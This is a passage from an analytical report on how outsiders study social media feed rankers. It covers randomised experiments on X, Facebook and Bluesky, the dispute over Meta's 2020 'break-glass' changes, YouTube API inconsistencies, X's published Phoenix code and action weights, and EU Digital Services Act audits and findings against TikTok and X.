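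About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the study separately measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for them and of switching it off for everyone else.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritise issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
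| Consider investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other (affective polarization).

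To investigate the mechanism, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The share of posts from news organisations was 26.7% in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists was 21.5% and 27.3% respectively. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. Those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed, which could explain why switching the algorithm off made no difference to people who already used it.

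This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly because no one was randomly assigned to switch the algorithm on and later off again. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and they used X more. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the two groups may differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as a desire for control. The estimates for switching on are also imprecise because they come from only about 1,200 people. The 95% confidence interval for Republican priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

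The results are good evidence that X's ranker shifted some opinions in 2023, but much weaker evidence about the present feed, because X has since replaced that ranker. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed the algorithm without their knowledge even during the seven weeks.

### What users say they want

People may read and answer posts that they would rather not see. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of outrage, examined this with 715 American users in September and October 2024. A survey measured how much each person cared about 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and their feed of followed accounts, and the researchers scored the posts on the same values.

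Posts from followed accounts tended to match people's stated values, but X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein traced the conflict mainly to replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from more common actions, and people often replied to posts they disagreed with. Stanford HAI summarises the study as showing that people engage more with content they disagree with, but Epstein's account supports this only for replies, not for likes and reposts.

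The study was observational, so it could not establish that replying caused people to see more provocative posts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, lent support to that explanation when he responded that the algorithm had once favoured replies and that its reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". Bier added that X had recently multiplied the weight of that prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The admission is more convincing than the claimed improvement because it was unflattering to the company and matched what outsiders had found independently. Bier's post gave no data that outsiders could use to check the improvement.

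In an earlier audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) similarly found that ranking by engagement amplified emotional posts hostile to other groups, which users said made them feel worse. Ranking by what people say they want might reduce this, but some people might choose divisive posts even after reflection. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a tool that lets people set the importance of different values and re-ranks their Twitter feeds to match. Such a feed still depends on a model's estimate of which values a post expresses. Epstein also warned that it could become an echo chamber, in which people see only posts that share their values.

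### The dispute over Meta's 2020 experiments

The largest collaboration between a platform and academics seemed to show that ranking had little political effect. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ranked one. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw different political content, but the change had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Facebook users with the chronological feed also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that the ranking algorithm had been limiting such content.

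Meta had changed that algorithm during the study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the company made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

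Guess and colleagues reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is set at 100, the ranked share was 59.1. For a rough estimate, suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment. Without them, the ranked share would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, and the gap would have been about 22% instead of 41%. Neither assumption is quite right, because the changes did not cover the whole period, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the amount of election misinformation was changing. The critics therefore claim only that the changes may explain a considerable part of the gap.

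The randomisation was still sound, so the experiment's estimate of the difference between a chronological feed and the ranked feed Facebook was running at the time remains valid. But it would be a mistake to treat the result as a description of Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. An editor at *Science*, which published the study, said the paper needed no correction but that the journal cared about how people cited it before the next election, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and its academic partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions.

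Two of the study's authors, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), later strongly disagreed with a related charge, that the academics had let Meta control how they coded their variables. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, they did agree that companies have too much power over access to data. Their critics responded in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. The authors' defence of their independence doesn't settle this last point, because a fully independent team would also have measured an altered feed and would have needed to tell readers about the change.

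Gauthier and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about the null result on attitudes. Meta's experiment only switched the algorithm off. On X, switching it off had no effect either, but switching it on did. If people had already followed the accounts that Facebook's algorithm promoted, a few months without it might change little. Repeating the experiment now would not settle the question about 2020 because, as Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Facebook and Instagram have changed greatly since then. Instagram, for instance, made its feed much more algorithmic in the summer of 2021.

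### Test accounts and donated data

Companies constantly run experiments on their users, but they seldom publish them or let academics take part. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the ways outsiders work around this. With each method, they give up some control, realism or scale.

Test accounts, like those that exposed TikTok's false reasons about comments, give the auditor the most control over the user. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes test accounts run by language models. The researchers can vary the simulated user's identity and behavior separately, which helps them find out which one a platform responds to.

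The main weakness of these audits is that their results depend on the auditor's choices, such as what the accounts watch, for how long, and how to process the data. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) cites earlier work which found that auditors often make arbitrary choices without disclosing or justifying them. The paper also gives an example from its own audit, in which a bot asked AI systems to recommend restaurants, cafes and bars. At first, businesses listed with an outside data provider seemed to have 1.70 times the odds of being recommended. The auditors then found errors in how their software matched business names. When they fixed these and reanalysed the same answers, the ratio was 0.84 and no longer statistically significant.

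A test account may also watch every video to the end or keep watching when a person would get bored, and a platform that detects the automation may treat it differently from a real user's account.

Donated data come from real people, who install software that records what a platform shows them. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, used this method to test whether YouTube's controls change its recommendations. It collected 567,880,195 recommended videos from 22,722 volunteers, or about 25,000 each. This dataset is large enough to contain many examples of rare recommendations.

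But the volunteers came from Mozilla's community, and people who sign up to report bad recommendations probably differ from the average YouTube user. Collecting more videos from the same volunteers would not correct this. Without random assignment, donated data also mix the platform's decisions with the donor's. If a donor's feed is full of videos about guns, researchers can't tell from the data alone whether YouTube introduced the subject or the donor kept searching for it.

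### Browser tools that re-rank feeds

Outsiders can use a browser extension to run a randomised experiment on a commercial platform without its permission. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such extension for X. When a participant loads the For You feed, X sends a batch of 35 posts, five of them ads. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and sends the text to the researchers' server. One model picks out the political posts and another scores them for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes. The server then moves the hostile posts up or down, depending on the participant's experimental group, and returns the batch to the browser.

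The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign and involved 1,256 people, according to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*. The researchers measured polarization with feeling thermometers, on which people rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees. Changing the amount of hostile content moved the gap between a person's two ratings by about two degrees.

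Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their usual feeds or to see one of five alternative rankings. One moved up posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another inserted news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Averaged over all five, the alternatives narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. For comparison, the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

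The alternatives reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. They found statistically significant effects on three of the ten outcomes they had committed to testing. It is unlikely that all three are due to chance, though one might be.

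The method's main weakness is that the extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants who also used these services on their phones saw the ordinary feeds there. That probably made the measured effects smaller. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the final sample, and the last survey received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups, which supports comparing the groups, but the remaining participants may still not be typical of all users.

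Unlike an audit, these experiments measure what happens when researchers change the order of posts. They reveal little about why X sent those 35 posts.

### Experiments on Bluesky

On Bluesky, a smaller social network with an open design, researchers can write the whole ranking algorithm because anyone can publish a custom feed for others to subscribe to. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) reports roughly 40,000 feeds from 18,000 creators. A feed can draw on every public post, whereas a browser extension mostly works with posts the platform has already selected.

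Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 American Bluesky users over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users by ranking toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters lower.

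The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* gives a post-election increase of 57.3% for political posts alone, so the figure near 80% presumably describes outrage. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, though they did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

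The researchers wrote all three algorithms, so they knew exactly what differed between the groups and could be sure that nobody changed the feeds halfway through. Outsiders have not had that knowledge and assurance in any experiment on X or Facebook. However, the researchers' engagement feed only imitates the general approach of commercial rankers, without the data and models that X or Meta would use.

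The main weakness is that Bluesky's users lean to the left. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a Bluesky feed for academic papers, warns that results from such experiments may not apply elsewhere. Outrage, for example, might spread differently on a service where the two parties are more evenly matched.

### YouTube's inconsistent research tool

Many outside studies begin with a platform's official research tool, which can introduce errors before the analysis starts. YouTube, for example, lets researchers' software search its videos through an application programming interface (API), which returns data instead of a web page. Each search returns at most 500 videos, so researchers often split a long period into days or hours and search each one separately.

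Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, tested whether this produces the same data twice. The test covered six past events or topics, including the Brexit referendum and the 2014 World Cup. For each one, the software searched every hour of a four-week period, which took 4,032 queries in total. Efstratiou ran the same queries 16 times over 12 weeks in 2025 and compared the results with a measure called Jaccard similarity:

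J = videos in both sets / videos in either set

In the worst case, J fell to about 0.3. If two searches return 500 videos each and share 231 of them (46%), they contain 769 different videos in total, so J is 231 / 769 = 0.30.

Deleted videos can't explain this, because later searches also returned old videos that earlier ones had missed. The limit on results can't explain it either, since no hour produced more than 31 videos. The total for each topic stayed fairly steady while the particular videos changed, which suggests that YouTube returns a sample and rotates it over time. Results for the Higgs boson, by far the smallest topic, were much more consistent.

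For *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) ran eleven queries every week for six months, on subjects such as Eurovision, obesity and the war in Ukraine. The number of videos they could retrieve for a given period dropped sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication, although the videos were still on YouTube. Sorting by relevance, the default setting, also brought in many off-topic videos.

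Suppose a researcher uses this tool in June and again in September to check whether YouTube has removed videos about an election. The September search might return half as many videos, and the researcher could wrongly report a mass removal. Efstratiou recommends using narrower queries and, wherever possible, looking videos up by ID, which is more reliable. Neither audit tested what ordinary viewers see, so the findings are more about the evidence available to researchers than about YouTube's recommendations.

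### Where the methods disagree

The experiments seem to contradict one another about whether feeds polarize people.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down | Ten days | About 2 degrees |
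| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Six months | About 1.5 degrees |

The two experiments that found an effect used rankings the researchers designed to change users' exposure to particular kinds of content. Switching to a chronological feed is less targeted. It removes some provocative posts but brings back everything that followed accounts post, including angry material the ranker would have left out, so the effects may partly cancel. The four results could all be correct, since no two experiments tested the same change on the same platform.

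Researchers also disagree about whether recommendations or people's own choices are responsible for extreme viewing. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) call it a misperception that average exposure to problematic content is high, or that algorithms are largely responsible for it. But the Bluesky experiment and the audit by Milli and colleagues both found that ranking by engagement amplifies hostile posts.

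An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Of 1,000 people, 990 watch two extreme videos a month, one of which the platform recommended. The other ten subscribe to extremist channels and watch 1,000 such videos each, none of them recommended. Recommendations have doubled the typical person's exposure, but they account for 990 of the 11,980 views, or about 8%. Researchers who study the typical person will emphasise the doubling, while those who count views will emphasise the subscribers.

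Test accounts follow a script, so researchers can use them to see what a platform recommends but not how many people would accept the recommendations. Data donated by users include their choices, but a record that starts today can't show what led someone to subscribe to a channel three years ago.

That history matters because Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm influenced which accounts people went on to follow. If five of the ten subscribers in the example found their channels through a recommendation, one could attribute another 5,000 views to the platform, raising its share from 8% to 50%. To measure this on YouTube, researchers would have to randomly vary the recommendations that new users receive and follow those users for years. Only YouTube could run that experiment. In 2023 the company also removed the API feature that listed related videos, one of the few ways outsiders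 had to trace where its recommendations lead.

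## Published code and audits required by law

Outsiders who can't run experiments on a platform can learn about its ranking in two other ways. The company may publish its code, as Twitter did in 2023 and did again several times in 2026 under its new name, X. Or the law may require the company to assess its own systems, pay for an audit and answer a regulator's questions, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does. Published code mostly helps people understand a ranker's mechanism, while the Act's requirements focus more on how a ranker behaves and whom it might harm.

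### Twitter's release in 2023

On March 31, 2023, Twitter published part of the code behind its For You feed on GitHub. The release included programs for training the ranking models, but not the trained models or the data. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, publishing those would have violated users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside Twitter could run the system to find out why it had recommended a particular tweet.

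The main model, the Heavy Ranker, used hundreds of hand-engineered features (inputs that engineers define, such as whether a post has an image or how many followers its author has). According to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, engineers also weighted these features by hand. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, instead describes a deep learning system that made predictions from thousands of signals, which implies that the model learned most of those weights in training.

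Engineers set the weights on the predicted actions. By Messing's account, a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author then answered as 75. These weights were probably the most informative numbers in the release. Twitter adjusted them too often to include them in the code itself, so it published them in a separate file, which it soon revised.

Some readers misinterpreted real lines of the published code. An early rumour held that Twitter pushed down tweets about Ukraine, but Messing found that the code belonged to Spaces, Twitter's audio chat product. Others mistook code that only helped to collect candidates for the feed's ranking parameters. To avoid such mistakes, a reader has to trace which product uses a piece of code and at what stage.

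The code also labelled tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, and by prominent Democrats and Republicans. Messing explains that these labels fed statistics into the company's testing system, so staff could see how a proposed change would affect those accounts. Twitter deleted this part of the code soon after the release. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann says earlier versions of the code revealed a preference for Musk's posts. The labels alone don't establish that, because counting how many people see Musk's tweets is different from raising their scores. But if managers rejected every change that lowered the count, the effect could be much the same as raising the scores.

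### A transformer in place of engineered features

Musk had promised to keep the 2023 code up to date, but X did not, according to Social Media Today. In January 2026, X published code for a new ranker. heise points out that the release lacked the action weights, the model's parameters and the training data, although *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) calls it the complete source code. Musk promised a new version every four weeks, but the next update listed in X's documentation is dated May 15, almost four months later.

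The new ranker, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. X adapted its code from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released. Phoenix uses a record of what a person has liked, replied to and shared to predict the probabilities of 15 actions the person might take on a candidate post. The system then combines these predictions in a weighted sum, as the older one did. Phoenix scores each candidate without access to the others, so a post's predictions don't depend on what else is in the batch.

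X's feed still uses filters and scoring rules that engineers wrote. The filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts containing words the person has muted. One rule lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. X says that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system", which may be true of Phoenix but isn't true of the whole feed.

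The change of model also affects what an auditor could test. Someone with a trained copy of the Heavy Ranker could have doubled an author's follower count, kept everything else the same and measured how the predictions changed. If Phoenix has no input for follower count, this test is impossible. Phoenix might still rank popular authors higher, because it learns from the histories of people who interacted with them.

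Wiedemann similarly argues that any political bias would now be in the trained model instead of in readable code. He also claims that the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The published code contains no evidence for or against this. The experiments on X's feed give it some support, but they took place before Phoenix.

The May release added a small pre-trained version of Phoenix, with two layers and four attention heads, and a program that runs retrieval and ranking in sequence, as X does in production. A researcher could use this model to see how the parts work together or to practise methods such as activation patching, but its scores would not match those X's users get. Training the same network twice can produce different scores, and a much smaller network's scores could differ from the production model's by more.

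### The weights X published in August 2026

X released far more on August 13, 2026. The published code grew to roughly 10 to 15 times its previous size, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Slashdot. It now included the code that trains and runs Phoenix in production, the systems that limit a post's visibility, and the action weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports these values:

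| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

A reply now had ten times the weight of a like, down from 54 times in 2023. This suggests that X had come to value replies less relative to likes, although the two sets of weights apply to predictions from different models.

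Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes. X added a note the next day to point out that the weights apply to one viewer's predicted probabilities, not to the number of likes and reports a post has received, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose the model gives a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report:

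like: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

report: −234 × 0.00005 = −0.0117

The report prediction then cancels less than half of the like prediction. X also says that a negative reaction counts only if the person reacting saw the post in their home feed, and that it mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect on its ranking. A reader can look for the home-feed condition in the code, but would need the trained model to check how a reaction affects recommendations to similar people.

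Other settings are just as easy to read. The system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow by 0.75, so these posts need an original score a third higher to rank equally with posts from accounts the person follows. It also moves some posts by little-known authors up to around the 15th or 16th position. The limits for this boost include 1,000 followers, 1,000 views and an age of 24 hours, though some settings vary between experimental groups. The boost therefore uses follower counts, the kind of feature that X said in May it had eliminated.

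The visibility filters explain why an author can suddenly stop reaching new readers while still getting replies from regular ones, which had puzzled many authors. For instance, the system can stop recommending a post with a spam label but still show it to the author's followers.

X also began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets users download a summary of the labels applied to their account and posts over the past month. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that users need to have posted at least ten times in that month. In September X added information about posts it had made less visible because of local laws, according to Washenko (2026) in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*. A user who wants to know why their audience shrank may learn more from this summary than from the entire codebase.

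### Questions a reader of the code can answer

| | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action weights | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Model that outsiders can run | No | No | Small pre-trained version | Small versions and production training code |
| Parameters of the production model | No | No | No | No |
| Users' data | No | No | No | No |

The August code shows which actions affect a score, which rules remove a post before ranking, and what would happen to a given set of predictions if X changed a weight. This is enough to refute some rumours, such as the one about 468 likes.

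The code X published isn't enough to explain why Phoenix gave a post a 4% chance of a reply from one person and 2% from another. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists omissions that include Phoenix's trained parameters, the prompts for the language model that classifies posts, the ad auction, and several cutoffs that X replaced with the placeholder 9.99. People can run the ranker themselves outside the company, as Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch, but X supplied synthetic data for this. A ranker trained on those data has learned nothing from X's real users, so running it can't establish whether the live feed favours one political party.

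A reader also has to trust that X's servers run the published code. Messing saw no sign in 2023 that Twitter's code was inauthentic, which is reassuring but doesn't test what the servers ran. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to let third parties check that it matched the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). X gave unnamed researchers a preview of the August release, but reading code in advance doesn't verify what the servers run. Cryptographic proofs could verify this for the ranking model, but they would require a lot of computing.

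Even an accurate release goes out of date. If the user named Mick read the code correctly, X had changed the weights for both "not interested" and a like by December 2026, and the penalty for "not interested" had fallen from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act doesn't oblige companies to publish code. It gives them duties and lets regulators demand evidence that they have fulfilled them. These are the main ones that apply to ranking:

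| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of recommender systems in the terms of service, with the reasons for their relative importance and any options for changing them |
| 34 | Assess the service's systemic risks at least once a year, including how recommender systems influence them |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
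| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling the user |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data |

Article 27 applies to online platforms generally, with an exception for small companies. The others apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Some of these duties are much easier to audit than others. To check Article 38, an auditor can open two accounts, give them different viewing histories, turn off profiling and see whether their feeds still differ in ways that match those histories. Article 27 is also fairly easy to check, but a company can comply without revealing much. The statement "We recommend posts based on what you have liked and replied to" would have been true of both the Heavy Ranker and Phoenix, although X had replaced the model and changed the value of a reply.

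Article 34 takes more judgement to audit. It requires companies to assess systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's well-being. An auditor can easily confirm that a company has written an assessment, but judging whether it is good enough requires evidence about how the feed affects people.

The auditor's opinion on compliance is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not examine something or reach a conclusion about it, the report must explain why. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or justify doing something else. The company must later publish the report, but may first remove confidential information. The European Commission can also investigate a large platform itself.

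### The finding on TikTok's rabbit holes

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which a person who interacts with one type of video gets more like it. The Commission says this can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

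*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. One of these may be harmless, but officials were concerned about the effect of watching hundreds or thousands of similar videos in a row, particularly on young and vulnerable people. TikTok can't solve this by removing videos that break its rules, because these videos comply with them.

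The Commission found fault with both TikTok's assessment of the risk from rabbit holes and its measures against it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's risk assessment report for 2025, in which the company acknowledges that repeatedly viewing certain kinds of material may harm well-being even if every video is within the rules. But TikTok rates this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers extended use, dangerous challenges and people comparing themselves with others. It rates the category's severity as Medium-High, its probability as Likely, and the risk that remains after safeguards as Medium. Readers cannot tell from these ratings how much rabbit holes contributed to them, or whether the risk is greater for a 13-year-old than for an adult.

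TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to keep its models from recommending a series of similar videos. The report doesn't specify how much repetition they allow. TikTok supports the Medium rating by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these removals don't measure dispersion, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits. If 40 of a teenager's next 100 videos are sad but permitted, those 40 would still appear even if TikTok removed every prohibited video.

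A better test would compare how many similar videos people see with and without dispersion. TikTok may already have had the data for this. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported that an internal TikTok review showed the company had kept a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok kept records of what both groups saw, it could have reported the effect of its safeguards directly.

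The Commission concluded that dispersion was ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The last point fits what TikTok users had told researchers. Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is plausible, because the question was what the feed shows someone who keeps watching sad videos, and investigators can measure that without knowing any parameters. But they also had the internal documents, so the case doesn't show that outside observation would have been enough.

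The main weakness of the Commission's evidence is that the Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. An analysis of 20,000 videos could cover 200 feeds with 100 videos each, or 20 feeds with 1,000 each, and the second would be much weaker evidence of how often people fall into rabbit holes. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence, but independent researchers can't currently check it. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The findings are not final, and TikTok can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

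The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch. This would change what the ranker optimises, so the Commission can ask for it without knowing how the current model works. A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would ban platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement alone.

### The grounds for the fine on X

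X's fine had little to do with ranking. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined the company €120 million on three grounds:

- The blue checkmark was deceptive, because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were.
- X's public repository of advertisements lacked required information, such as an ad's content and who had paid for it, and was slow to use.
- X failed to give researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. Its terms banned eligible researchers from collecting the data independently, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

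Six weeks later, X published its new ranking code, partly, heise suggests, to counter accusations that it lacked transparency. The code does not remedy any of the three breaches. A researcher who wants to know whether X recommends more posts from one party than another needs data on posts and on who saw them, and the repository contains neither.

The same thing had happened in 2023. Messing noted that Twitter released its code just as it raised the price of its research data to about $500,000 a year, which made the system the code described very difficult to audit.

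### Access to data in the UK

Smart Data Research UK, a British public programme, set up a taskforce that examined this problem for a year and published its conclusions in September 2026. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises them for the programme. Researchers still face significant barriers to obtaining the data they need to study online harms, and platforms have restricted or withdrawn many of the tools they once offered. For example, Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, in 2024.

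*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou et al., 2026) says that no single source of data is likely to meet every need. The taskforce recommends improving three sources. Researchers could collect public pages automatically, with clearer legal guidance and eventually a law to protect those working in the public interest. Users could donate their own data through a standard process. Parliament could create an independent intermediary that approves researchers and gives them secure access to data held by the platforms.

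Public pages contain what people posted, but not what a feed showed each person. Donated data can include the feed, but only for people who volunteer. Of these sources, only the intermediary could provide records for a representative sample of users, or the results of a company's own experiments, such as TikTok's control group. The intermediary is also the furthest from being set up. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set up a system of researcher access, but the government would still have to decide how to run and fund the intermediary and how it should deal with platforms.

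EU law already provides a right of this kind. Article 40 lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms. Boutopoulou describes its early use as showing how hard it is to turn a legal right into working access. X was fined for failing to provide even public data.

### The case for legal audits and the objections

The best argument for audits required by law is that they can obtain evidence no outsider could get by asking, such as TikTok's internal documents. An auditor could also request the results of a company's A/B tests, which might settle questions that browser-extension experiments can only approximate. X's code releases don't provide this kind of access, because X decides what to include and when.

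The audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The Act reduces this risk by forbidding fees that depend on the result, limiting an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company, and restricting the other services the auditor can sell to it. The auditor can still depend on the client for up to a decade. A stronger safeguard is that the Commission may investigate the same question and reach a different conclusion, which would embarrass an auditor who had approved a poor assessment. However, officials said they had spent two and a half years building the tools for such investigations, so they can't check every audit.

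Vague standards are a more serious problem. The Act does not define how many sad videos in a row are too many, or what makes a risk Medium. An auditor could confirm that TikTok followed its own method for that rating, even though the method relied on removals that had nothing to do with dispersion. Isola proposes judging safeguards by how often and for how long people get harmful sequences of recommendations. Regulators could require each company to report such a measure without setting the same limit for every service. An auditor would then have a number to reproduce. A company could still choose a flattering definition of "similar videos", but it would have to state it openly.

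Companies also object that audits could expose trade secrets. X's August release weakens this argument for action weights, since the company published its own. The argument is stronger for defences against abuse. X withheld several cutoffs, and Twitter left out most of the training code for its policy-violation classifiers in 2023, because spammers could use such details to stay just below a limit. An auditor or regulator can examine a secret without publishing it, but everyone else must then judge the audit from a report with parts removed.

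The hardest objection to answer is that the system may change before anyone reads the audit. Between January and August 2026, X published its new ranker, gave priority to posts from people who follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*), and released a new set of weights. An audit of the ranker in January would have described the August feed poorly. The Act partly allows for this by requiring a company to reassess the risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. But a long series of small changes might never trigger that requirement.

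An auditor could instead examine the tests that every change must pass before launch, since these usually stay in use longer than any version of the ranker. This would be particularly useful for self-updating systems such as YouTube's. But it would work only if the tests measured the harm in question. A test that blocks any change increasing the number of prohibited videos would still allow one that fills a teenager's feed with permitted videos about sadness.

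## Ranking failures and the organisation of the companies

When a ranker fails in public, the time its engineers take to find the cause is some evidence of how well they understand the system. Most of the public record of these failures comes from leaked documents, brief company statements and journalists. In one case, engineers could not find a fault for months. In another, staff explained the effects of a harmful change fairly quickly, but managers were slow to reverse it.

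### Facebook's demotion fault

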